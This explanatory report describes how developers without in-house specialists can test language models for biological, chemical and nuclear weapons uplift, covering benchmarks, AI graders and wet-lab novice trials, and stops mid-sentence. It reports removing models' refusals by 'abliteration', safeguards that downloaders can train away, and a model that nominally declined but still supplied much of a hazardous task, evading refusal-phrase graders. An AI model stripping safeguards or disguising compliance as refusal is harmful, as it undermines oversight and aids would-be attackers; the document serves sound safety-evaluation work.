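# Testing AI models for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons risk without in-house experts or security clearances

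## What does testing a model for weapons uplift involve?

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI model's help than with their other resources, such as a search engine or a university library. Measuring it always requires a comparison with those resources, because a model that recites a chemistry textbook gives no uplift by doing so to someone who owns the textbook. Developers of large language models worry most about uplift for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, known together as CBRN. Chemical weapons harm people through toxic substances, and biological weapons do so through living organisms or the toxins they make. Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, while nuclear weapons release energy by fission or fusion.

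The largest AI companies employ or hire specialists for this work. "Small developer" here means a startup, university group or volunteer project that releases models without its own team of weapons specialists. Small developers range from the public project behind Apertus, a pair of models with 8 and 70 billion parameters led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS, to the well-funded startup Reflection AI, whose *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes a set of biological-weapons tests. Many small developers release open-weight models, which means they publish the trained parameters. Anyone can then run and modify the model, and no one can recall it.

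### The five steps of a test

Testers first choose a threat, which consists of an attacker, a weapon, and a stage of the work between the first idea and the attack. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting such tests, gives the example of a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, trying to make one of the pathogens that US rules control most tightly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, divides a biological attack into ideation, design, acquisition, building, release and amplification. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, describes the most detailed threat. It defines a novice (for biology, someone with at least one college course in the subject but no finished degree),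 includes a one-page life history for the attacker, and sets a budget of $7,500.

An engineer can copy all of this, but copying does not show which stage actually stops people, and published threat models differ on that. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) assumed a moderately sophisticated attacker working at home. They left out biological weapons because making them takes specialised equipment, and nuclear weapons because the parts are so hard to obtain and assemble. They wrote that tests for both matter for frontier models but are not a primary concern for a medium-sized one. McCaslin and colleagues' example also starts from the difficulty of making a weapon but draws the opposite conclusion. If novices are held back by laboratory technique, the model to worry about is one that teaches it. Deciding which inference fits a 70-billion-parameter model requires knowing what people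 get wrong in laboratories, which skill in machine learning does not provide.

The big companies' policies give uneven guidance on which attackers to consider. Zhang (2026) reviewed twelve developers' policies in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* and found that some describe attackers only as "low skilled" or "well-resourced", without defining those terms. Zhang proposes describing attackers on a form with six entries: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A small developer could fill in the form without help, and would then at least know which attackers its test had left out.

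Next, specialists have to write the tasks, because a good question about laboratory troubleshooting describes a fault that really occurs at the bench and has one defensible answer. In the procedure that McCaslin and colleagues describe as good practice, two people with doctorates in microbiology write the marking scheme, two more check it independently, and the testers throw out every question on which the checkers disagree. An engineer without such colleagues can download a finished question set and run it, but the set covers only the threats its writers chose. A developer who runs questions about viruses learns very little about whether the model could help someone make nerve agents.

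Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability by removing whatever makes it look weaker than it is, and it is the part of testing that engineers know best. Safety training is the most obvious example, because a model may refuse a question it could answer. Xu and colleagues therefore also ran their weapons tests on "abliterated" copies, which no longer refuse. Formatting errors can also lower a model's score. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, some models copied a stray dollar sign from the answer template, so the marking software treated clear answers as missing.

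Rich companies can also get elicitation wrong. An outside *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined one biology task Anthropic had set its model. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model was allowed a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. Developers can increase the model's allowance without a biologist's help. A biologist does help when the test is a conversation, because someone who knows the work can recognise a vague answer and ask the next question.

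Multiple-choice answers are trivial to grade because software can match letters, but nearly everything else is hard. Grading a written procedure requires a judge who can tell whether it would work or only looks plausible. *Biorisk-gym* (Dalal, Kasarla and Laino, 2026), a student prototype that uses a small language model as judge, describes how a weak judge passes reasonable-looking steps, while a strong one catches that a solution's acidity is wrong for the enzyme in it. The Apertus results depend on this skill. The abliterated models produced realistic-looking weapon recipes, and Xu and colleagues concluded that none contained enough for assembly at home or added anything to what is on the web. That may well be right, but the conclusion is only as reliable as the chemistry knowledge of whoever reached it, which is presumably why the team also gave Spiez Laboratory, part of the Swiss civil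 protection office, early access.

Gupta and colleagues had every plan marked by at least two technical experts and two experts on terrorism or organised crime. The experts did not know whether a model had helped to write the plan. Another marker was added when scores differed by three or more points on an eleven-point scale. Few small developers could pay for that. A language model can do much of the marking if specialists first check a sample of its grades. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, three microbiologists re-mark a tenth of 1,920 answers and compare their grades with the model's.

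Testers then have to decide whether the results make the model a concern. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, which compared big developers' policies as of May 2025, found that they nearly agreed that a model is a concern if it "significantly" helps people with little scientific training to make a biological weapon, but had not agreed on what "significantly" means. The companies also used different baselines. OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, and Amazon with whatever was public at the time. If the baseline keeps moving, each new model can seem to add little to the last one while the total uplift keeps growing.

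Before they began, Gupta and colleagues wrote down what would count as a material difference between people with and without the model. The difference had to be statistically significant at the 5% level, after correction for the number of comparisons, and at least a tenth of the scale (one point on an eleven-point scale). It had to meet these conditions both for plans that people wrote with the model from the start and for plans they had written alone and then revised with it. This rule is demanding, since a model that only helped people improve plans they already had would not meet it.

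An engineer can do this arithmetic and can also run the same tests on open models already in circulation. That comparison gives a first idea of marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what is already possible with existing models and other sources. People who study attacks would need to judge whether one point in eleven would make any difference to a real attack.

### The ladder of methods

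Testers have five main methods, in rising order of cost and realism.

1. A knowledge benchmark is a fixed set of written questions with answers prepared by specialists. In the words of *BioTIER* (2026), such tests probe what a model "knows". One engineer can run a finished set.
2. An agent task gives the model software tools and a job to complete, such as writing instructions for a laboratory robot. *ABC-Bench* (2026) is a collection of these, and major AI firms already use it before release. Specialists design the jobs; running them is engineering.
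3. In expert questioning, which the field calls red-teaming, specialists play the attacker in open conversation with the model and follow up whatever looks promising. The result depends heavily on who the specialists are.
4. A paper-based uplift trial compares people who plan an attack with the model against people who plan it with a search engine. Gupta and colleagues invited over 7,000 people to get 527 usable participants, and needed 67 specialists to grade the plans. Nobody carried any of them out.
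5. A wet-lab trial puts participants at a bench to do physical work on harmless stand-in tasks, with or without the model. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) names practical skill as one of the main barriers for novices, which no written test measures directly. That study was itself too small for statistically significant results.

The Frontier Model Forum remarks that uplift studies do not require biosafety experts. This is true of the participants, who are supposed to be novices, but Amazon's trial still relied on 67 experts for grading. Results also do not carry over from one method to another. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written benchmarks, computer tasks and laboratory work.

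### Ruling out and ruling in

Most of the cheap tests can support only one of two conclusions, that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. On a rule-out test, a low score is good evidence of safety, but a high score does not prove danger. A test on which a high score is good evidence of danger is called a rule-in test. For a learner driver, an easy written quiz on road signs is a rule-out test, because someone who fails it is not ready to drive, while someone who passes may still be unable to park or brake in time. The rule-in test is an hour on the road with an examiner.

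In McCaslin and colleagues' example, science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert laboratory skill, since the test is much easier than real laboratory work. A score above 60% is weak evidence of danger and a reason for further testing. The inference from a low score holds only if the testers elicited the model's abilities properly, because a capable model can otherwise fail the test.

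Rule-out tests have worked poorly for the strongest models. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in 2025 because the company could no longer clearly rule out the danger. The same analysis found that models quickly reach the top of the public benchmarks, and that the implications for actual risk are uncertain. A small developer with a weak model may therefore get a usable answer from a public question set, while a startup with a strong model will get a high score and then need expensive methods it cannot run.

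### Uplift for whom?

A single figure for uplift would hide important differences between types of attacker, which Chan and colleagues describe. Lone novices gain information and help with troubleshooting, but their lack of skill with physical work still limits them. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment, so the same information helps them more. Insiders already have legitimate access to a laboratory, so they can get around the identity checks and monitoring that would catch others. States gain least in relative terms because they can already do so much, but a modest gain on top of trained staff, private data and good laboratories may matter more in absolute terms than a large gain for an amateur.

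A model can therefore give meaningful help to one kind of user but not another. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Each finding needed its own tests, because a trial with undergraduates can't show whether a model could replace those experts. A developer's report of "no significant uplift" is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of user.

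### Open release and the barriers to a full test

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can respond to problems found in testing, as Amazon did. Its trial found material uplift for radiological weapons only. The company added training data aimed at the weak spots, updated the filter that screens the model's traffic, and retested until the scores fell below the threshold. A developer that publishes weights can do the retraining only before release, and anyone who downloads the model can undo it with further training. Zhang notes that the developer also loses the ability to monitor how people use the model, tighten its filters or shut it down. If a specialist finds a problem a month after release, the developer can publish a warning and hold back the next model, but the released one stays in circulation. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore advises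 against applying test practices designed for closed models to open ones. It recommends estimating how much more dangerous a model becomes once someone removes its safeguards, an increase that is greater for larger models.

A small developer faces three barriers to a full test. First, specialists are scarce. The outside review of Mythos 5.1 estimated that even Anthropic's verdict may have relied on fewer than ten, with three for chemical weapons. Second, even a willing specialist can't easily pass on laboratory judgement, because much of it is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn at the bench and seldom write down. Third, some nuclear information is secret. The nuclear scenario in Amazon's trial was about smuggling material across a border, but a serious test of weapon design would involve what US law calls Restricted Data, which is secret no matter who produces it.

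## How far can ready-made biology and chemistry tests stand in for an expert?

A ready-made test lets a developer use specialists' judgement without employing them. The specialists choose the questions and decide which answers count as correct, and an engineer can then run the test on any model. The best-known example in biology is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the pandemic-prevention organisation SecureBio published in 2025 with support from the Frontier Model Forum.

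### How virologists wrote VCT

When an experiment fails, a virologist will often show a colleague a picture of the cells and ask what went wrong. Much of what the colleague knows isn't in any textbook, and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is an attempt to test this knowledge. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how SecureBio built it. The team recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate research (the average was nearly six), partly by talking to dozens of them at a conference. Sixty-eight people wrote over 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, with neither side knowing who the other was. People from outside the field then tried to find the answers with a web search, and SecureBio removed the questions they could answer, since a model gives no uplift on those. This left 322 questions, 221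 of them with an image.

For the human baseline, SecureBio gave virologists only questions in areas they had named as their strengths, and they averaged 22.1%. Models have to answer the whole test, so comparing the averages, if anything, favors the humans.

VCT covers methods that are useful for both vaccine research and weapons work, but SecureBio left out a small part of virology that it judged too dangerous to ask about. Virologists use everything the test covers in ordinary research, and SecureBio says that the test does not measure hazardousness as such. A high score means that the model gives good advice on difficult laboratory work, but it does not show whether that advice would help an attacker.

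### What a score of 22% means

Strict marking accounts for much of the experts' low average of 22% in their own field. Several of SecureBio's tests use a multiple-response format, in which each question comes with a list of statements. SecureBio marks these by exact match, so an answer earns credit only if it includes all the correct statements and no incorrect ones.

Guessing rarely works under this rule. There are 2ⁿ − 1 ways to select at least one of *n* statements, and only one of those selections is right. A blind guess therefore succeeds 1 time in 15 with four statements and 1 time in 1,023 with ten, compared with 1 time in 4 on an ordinary question with four options and one right answer.

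Exact matching also gives no credit for answers that are nearly right. If a question has five statements and someone judges each correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, their chance of getting the whole question right is *p*⁵. That is 22% if *p* is 0.74, and about 61%, which is what the best models now score, if *p* is 0.906. Real questions vary in length and people's mistakes aren't independent, so these are only illustrations. Still, an expert who scores 22% may be judging about three statements in four correctly, compared with about nine in ten for a model that scores 61%.

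The human score is also low because each answer in VCT is the consensus of a few virologists, and individual virologists were worse at identifying that consensus than SecureBio had expected. Leading models were surprisingly good at it. SecureBio attributes this to the models having absorbed what many specialists wrote in papers, forums and patents.

To compare its own score with a published one, a developer has to know the test's format and marking rule, which companies often leave out. STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria covering the threat, test construction, elicitation, model results, the human baseline and interpretation. A report gets one point, half a point or nothing on each. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three releases. Its reviewers found that Google's report on Gemini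 2.5 Pro fully or partly met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any single test, and Anthropic's report on Opus 4 at most 11 of 23. Developers also reported the same benchmarks, including VCT, in different ways.

A small developer can follow STREAM without hiring anyone, since it comes with a three-page template. But STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a useless test would get full marks if it were clearly described.

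### When every model beats the experts

The obvious way to use VCT as a rule-out test is to set the threshold at the expert average of 22%. A model that scores well below that probably can't replace a virologist's advice, assuming the testers elicited its abilities properly.

When SecureBio ran VCT on older models, it found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, before the test existed, already beat the median virologist. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025 and outperformed 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered. In April 2026 SecureBio measured GPT-5.5 at 52.0%, above every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) puts an early version of OpenAI's current flagship at about 61%, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6% in the report's chart. The model scored about the same on VCT-v2, a revision that is harder to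 solve by shortcuts, so test-taking tricks are unlikely to explain the result.

Once nearly every strong model scores above the threshold, VCT can't rule out danger for any of them. A high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous either, because the questions cover standard techniques and don't require anyone to carry them out. A specialist still has to work out what the score means for a particular attacker trying to make a particular weapon, a question the developer had hoped to avoid by using a ready-made test.

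The scores still carry some information, because 61% leaves room for improvement. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study from the research institute RAND, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. They found that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer differentiate between models, but a harder group still does. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real-world risk.

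A startup can use ready-made tests to estimate how much risk its model adds beyond that of open models already in circulation. SecureBio publishes a dashboard of scores for models from nine companies, all run with identical settings, and the startup can compare its own scores with these. Someone still has to judge whether a lead of a few points matters.

SecureBio has written a harder test, World-Class Biology (WCB), with 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of leading scientists have. Experts score under 15% on it. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%, higher than every expert except one, who had answered only two questions.

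*When AI outgrows our best scientists*, which Donoughe wrote as he stepped down as head of SecureBio's AI group, argues that ready-made tests are becoming less able to stand in for experts. Experts write the questions and other experts check the answers, so when a model is better than all of them, they can no longer supply a reliable answer key. SecureBio had already noticed a few VCT questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key. Donoughe suggests asking models to predict the results of new experiments and using those results as the answer key. He concedes that this doesn't work for ideas, judgements or research directions. Somebody would also have to run the experiments, so most small developers couldn't write such tests themselves.

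Donoughe also thinks that people overrate tacit knowledge. In SecureBio's experience, scientists overestimate their own abilities, how much their colleagues agree, and how hard it is to write down what they know. VCT is decent evidence that they overestimate the difficulty of writing it down. If he is right, a question set can hold more of a virologist's knowledge than sceptics assume. But a virologist who knows why a cell culture died doesn't necessarily know whether advice about dead cell cultures would help a terrorist, and better virology questions won't supply that knowledge.

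### SecureBio's other tests

VCT leaves out general laboratory methods and the most worrying pathogens, and SecureBio has since written tests for both. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers techniques that any molecular biology laboratory needs. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers practical work on a few pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially open to misuse. GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% on MBCT and 64.7% on HPCT, higher than every expert on each test. Progress is uneven, though, as GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better than its predecessor on HPCT but worse on MBCT and WCB.

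*ABC-Bench*, the collection of agent tasks, requires the model to produce a file, such as a program for a laboratory robot, instead of a written answer. Software then checks whether the file meets conditions that specialists set in advance. For the human baseline, biologists with doctorates or equivalent industry experience worked for a total of 175 hours. They had up to five hours per task and received $200 for each one they finished. Between nine and thirteen people completed each task, with average scores between 20% and 33%. Every model in the study beat the median human on all three tasks.

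SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* adds a caveat to that result. All three tasks involve programming in Python, and the biologists fell furthest behind on the programming. The baseline therefore measures their coding as well as their biology. Their motivation also varied. An engineer who saw only "beats the experts" would probably draw too strong a conclusion.

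*BioTIER* measures whether a model refuses. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts by hand, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of review and be approved unanimously. A model should refuse 398 of them when ordinary users ask and answer the other 144, which test whether it refuses harmless biology. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, that model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones, while the best systems refuse over 90% of the high-risk ones. For an open-weight model, such a score applies only to the version the developer releases, since anyone can train the refusals away.

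### Starting from the attack

SecureBio's knowledge tests start from laboratory work, while Nemesys Insights, the firm that worked on Amazon's uplift trial, starts from what an attacker has to do. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) gives the reasons for the second approach. Its most serious objection to large collections of unrelated questions is that the average score can mislead. A model might fail three quarters of the questions while its correct answers add up to fairly complete instructions for one step of an attack. It would be dangerous despite its low score. If that can happen, a low score on a general question set is weaker evidence of safety than the rule-out argument assumes.

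They also object that existing test sets neglect unsophisticated attackers, who are more likely to attempt an attack and gain more from basic help. They add that much of an attack, such as choosing a target and avoiding the police, has nothing to do with biology.

Ackerman and colleagues divide a bacterial attack into broad categories, then into elements, and then into tasks. They list what an attacker might want to know for each task before writing any prompts. The resulting set, the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3), has 1,010 prompts that a person with ordinary search tools could not easily answer. They acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody who writes such benchmarks has ever planned a biological attack, so the writers have to reason from past cases.

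B3 has no answer key, so it can name real weapons pathogens, which many test writers avoid, without giving readers the solutions. Developers also can't train a model on the answers. However, people have to judge every response. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of B3 on an unnamed open-source model. The trial needed 15 experts, some with doctorates in microbiology or a related science and others with knowledge of biodefence or the covert operations of terrorists and states. Each expert rated about 200 to 400 responses for accuracy, completeness, novelty, hazard to the public, and how likely a user would be to accept the answer.

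About 88% of the answers scored at least 6 out of 10 for accuracy, which on its own earned the model an F. Only 42% scored that high for completeness. Just 10% were accurate, complete and hazardous, and that fell to 1% when the threshold was raised to 8 out of 10. Ackerman and colleagues concluded that the model posed a relatively low risk. A test that marked answers only as right or wrong would have made the model look alarming. It took experts to see that most of the correct answers lacked detail or did little harm.

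Expert marking doesn't always produce a clear verdict, though. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) describes a smaller exercise in which Nemesys Insights gave the model 120 prompts and three specialists scored each answer without seeing the others' marks or the model's name. Nova Premier answered 78 directly, including 44 that the experts thought it should definitely have refused. Nemesys judged that the model had a capability "necessary but not sufficient" for crossing Amazon's threshold, which didn't settle whether the model had crossed it.

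### Chemistry has less to borrow

For a long time the standard public chemistry test was WMDP-Chem, part of the 2024 Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. A developer's safety policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes the whole benchmark as multiple-choice questions for "proxy measurement" of hazardous knowledge in biology, computer security and chemistry. Anyone can download the questions.

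WMDP-Chem is now mostly of historical interest. Any model may have been trained on its public questions, and Nemesys excluded WMDP questions from its work on Nova Premier because of this concern. McCaslin and colleagues also cite a finding that scores on the biology part levelled off well below 100%, which suggests that the test was saturated and that its answer key contained mistakes. A volunteer project with a weak model could still run the chemistry questions in an afternoon and be somewhat reassured by a low score, though a high score would mean very little.

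On 28 October 2026, the company Scale AI published a newer test, DualChem, which it built with CAISSI, the US government's AI testing centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that it has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts chose the questions and reviewers with doctorates checked them. Scale ran about 30 leading models, which were typically right about 50% of the time, with the best near 67%. FedScoop reported no score for human chemists, so these figures show how the models compare with each other but not with a specialist.

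The researchers also expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they found no such pattern. Models usually answered even when they had identified a possible harmful use for the question.

### Who can get the questions

Scale keeps DualChem's questions private so that models can't learn them. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to tests that circulate widely. Keeping the questions private makes the scores more trustworthy, but it also means that a small developer can't download DualChem and run it. Scale or the government would have to run it on the developer's unreleased model. Once an open-weight developer has released the weights, anyone who holds the test can score the model without asking, but by then a bad score comes too late to stop the release.

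Access to SecureBio's tests varies. Developers, safety researchers and policymakers can write to SecureBio about using *ABC-Bench*. *BioTIER* is available to developers for testing before release, and Reflection AI used it to test Beam, along with a marking scheme from Nemesys. HPCT, MBCT and WCB are not public. SecureBio licenses evaluations to several frontier labs, according to *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026). It keeps one test, on the use of specialised biological AI tools, for independent assessments and does not offer it for open licensing.

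SecureBio sets strict conditions when it runs a private test on a company's behalf. It doesn't share the solutions, and it reports only overall figures so that nobody can train a model to pass particular questions. It also keeps a separate set of tasks that no outsider sees, and compares results on the two sets to detect leaks. It asks some companies for money to cover its costs. A small developer that meets these conditions receives a trustworthy score but little detail about what its model got wrong.

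### Can an AI grader replace the specialist?

If software can't mark an open answer and experts are expensive, another language model might do the marking. This works reasonably well when specialists have already written down what a good answer contains. WCB, for instance, comes with lists of points that an answer must and must not include. Checking an answer against such a list is mostly careful reading, which language models do well.

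In McCaslin and colleagues' invented example, three microbiologists re-mark a sample of the AI grader's work. Their marks have a correlation of about 0.8 with the grader's, and they find no gross errors. Even so, models tend to favour answers from their own family. Their marks also vary from one run to the next, so the example takes the median of five. The grader could also make mistakes about the few answers that matter most and still have a correlation of 0.8 across all of them.

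B3 is much harder to mark automatically because it has no list to check answers against. Ackerman and colleagues say that long, open-ended answers rule out automated marking, which is true of a benchmark without a key but too strong in general, given tests like WCB. For B3, the grading model would have to determine whether a procedure works, and a developer without specialists couldn't tell whether it was right. A strong commercial model might also refuse to mark the most hazardous answers because of its safeguards.

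Even refusals can be miscounted. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, the model sometimes said it couldn't help, then described a safer alternative that contained much of what the original task asked for. On one task it declined in every run and still earned marks. A grader that searched only for refusal phrases would have recorded all those runs as safe. An AI grader can catch this if told to check, but a person has to notice the pattern first.

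An AI grader can save specialists a great deal of reading, but they have to do a larger share of the work as the answers become more open-ended.

### What SecureBio still does by hand

SecureBio owns these tests and has automated much of the work of running them, so its own practice is a fair guide to how far they can replace people. It received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, delivered preliminary findings four days later, and received updated versions from OpenAI on 6 November. It delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. In those 18 days, SecureBio ran five knowledge tests, two agent tasks and *BioTIER*, and its virologists also questioned the model themselves.

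The most important finding came from an automated test. On one hazardous agent task, an early version of the model with OpenAI's external filters switched off refused only 2.1% of requests. Earlier models had refused all of them under the same condition. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI sent a new version that refused every time. An engineer with access to the task could have found the problem without knowing any virology.

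The earlier assessment of GPT-5.5 gives a better idea of what the virologists add. Three specialists with doctorates spent about 22 hours talking with the model. When asked to plan experiments from a given set of samples, it proposed a series that largely matched a real study that was still unpublished. Only someone who knew of that study could have recognised the match. The specialists also noticed that the model would discuss concepts but usually withheld practical details. They concluded that this probably made it less helpful to novices but might still leave it useful to experienced people. They could not have judged this difference between attackers from a VCT score.

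Many startups could pay for 22 hours of work, but it is harder to find people like these three, who had 36 years of laboratory experience between them.

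## What can only a laboratory trial show?

The virologists who questioned GPT-5.5 could judge whether its advice was good, but they could only guess what a novice would do with it in the lab. A wet-lab trial tests this directly. Such trials are rare, and the results of the largest one so far were less alarming than those from the question sets.

### Why a correct answer may fail at the bench

A protocol might tell the reader to move cells to a fresh dish once they look healthy and crowded. A biologist can tell by looking when that is. A novice following the same correct instruction may wait a day too long, or kill the cells while moving them. The novice lacks tacit knowledge, which *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) divides into three kinds. The first is judgement that an expert could write down but usually hasn't. The second is muscle memory, such as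 steady pipetting. The third is knowledge held by a team whose members have worked out a procedure together.

Advice can also be wrong in ways that a novice can't see. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can plan a DNA assembly from start to finish, and the best system, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6%. The failed plans typically looked complete and well reasoned, and only someone who already knew what the experiment required could spot the mistakes.

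Jia and colleagues at SecureBio think, as Donoughe does, that people overrate tacit knowledge. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques such as pipetting and sterile work in days with a supervisor, or in weeks without one. Learning to run a whole protocol reliably or to recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Only learning to diagnose failures that no manual describes takes years, and they argue that the simplest route to misuse doesn't require that skill. If they are right, many novices should make considerable progress in a few weeks in a laboratory, even without a model.

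### The trial of 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before learning which group they were in.

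Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training, but no instruction in other techniques and no protocols. They were given a goal for each task and an inventory that included irrelevant materials, and they could try as often as they liked. After a pipetting exercise, they attempted three core tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA into plasmids (small rings of DNA), and producing adeno-associated virus, which is harmless. A fifth task was to measure an amount of RNA. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group had submitted them.

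*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

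Before the trial, the team chose success at all three core tasks as its main measure. Four people succeeded in the group with models and five in the other group. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with models cutting success to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half. As Active Site points out, one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

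The individual tasks give more information because more people succeeded at some of them. The difference in cell culture was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was larger (80% with models against 63% without) and significant, although the team did not correct for testing several tasks. People with models also finished cell culture about six days sooner. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

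They conclude that mid-2025 models did not substantially increase the number of novices who completed complex laboratory procedures, but probably gave a modest benefit. They do not conclude that the models were safe, and warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. For example, two in five people with access to models never gave them an image, although a picture of sick cells is an obvious thing to ask about. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

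Models help novices much more with computer tasks than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology tasks that needed no laboratory. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. This ratio can't be compared directly with the laboratory result, because accuracy on questions and success at the bench are different measures. But a developer who had run only the computer tasks would have expected a much larger effect than the laboratory trial found.

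### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, used the trial participants' notebooks and conversations with the models to check whether the models had enough knowledge and the novices failed for lack of manual skill. They looked at DNA assembly, in which participants first had to pick the right pieces from a bank of 17 fragments, a step that needs no manual skill.

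Much of the failure that looked like poor lab technique in the group with models began with a wrong choice at the computer. According to the original records, 60 people in that group ordered materials and 56 of them ordered the right ones, but only 12 of the 56 (21%) went on to succeed. Many had ordered several fragments that included the right ones, and the notebooks showed that 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four used the wrong assembly method. That left 29 people with a plan that could have worked, of whom 12 (41%) succeeded. Those 29 may have been the more able participants, so 41% is probably too high for the group as a whole. The conversations also show that the models frequently gave incorrect advice.

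This affects how long the trial's result will hold. When a company releases a new model, the advice improves but people's manual skill doesn't. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and give better answers to badly written questions. The low scores on *BenchBench-Cloning* don't contradict this, because picking fragments from a list is only one part of a complete plan.

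The cell-culture result also counts against a strong version of the tacit-knowledge argument. Keeping cells alive and uncontaminated is a standard example of a skill people learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices without a model managed it using web pages and videos.

### A pilot with ten people

Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, published a much smaller trial, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, in December 2025. Its researchers recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. All ten used the internet, and five also used OpenAI's o1 model. Over three days they had to get bacteria to take up a piece of DNA and make proinsulin, the precursor of insulin.

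Three of the five people with the model completed all three days on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with the model and three without. Laboratory analysis then confirmed proinsulin in samples from three people with the model and two without. Staff gave hints to anyone who was stuck, so these results don't show how people would do alone.

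The Los Alamos team recommends recording where each person goes wrong and what the model had told them. People differ so much in aptitude and motivation, and success is so hard to measure, that the team sees little point in a single test of whether uplift occurred, even with a larger group. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk, the model kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no red button. A statistical test would have recorded only that these people were slow or failed. The observation also suggests a safeguard: models could refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment.

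The later analysis of the Active Site notebooks supports this view, since it explained more about the trial than the main result did. But a developer can't work out from a list of mechanisms how many more people would succeed with the model. A trial needs both the list and that number, and the number is more expensive to obtain.

### How many people would it take?

Suppose that 5% of novices succeed without a model, which is close to what the Active Site trial found, and that a developer wants to know whether its model doubles this to 10%. The usual standard is a test at the 5% significance level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

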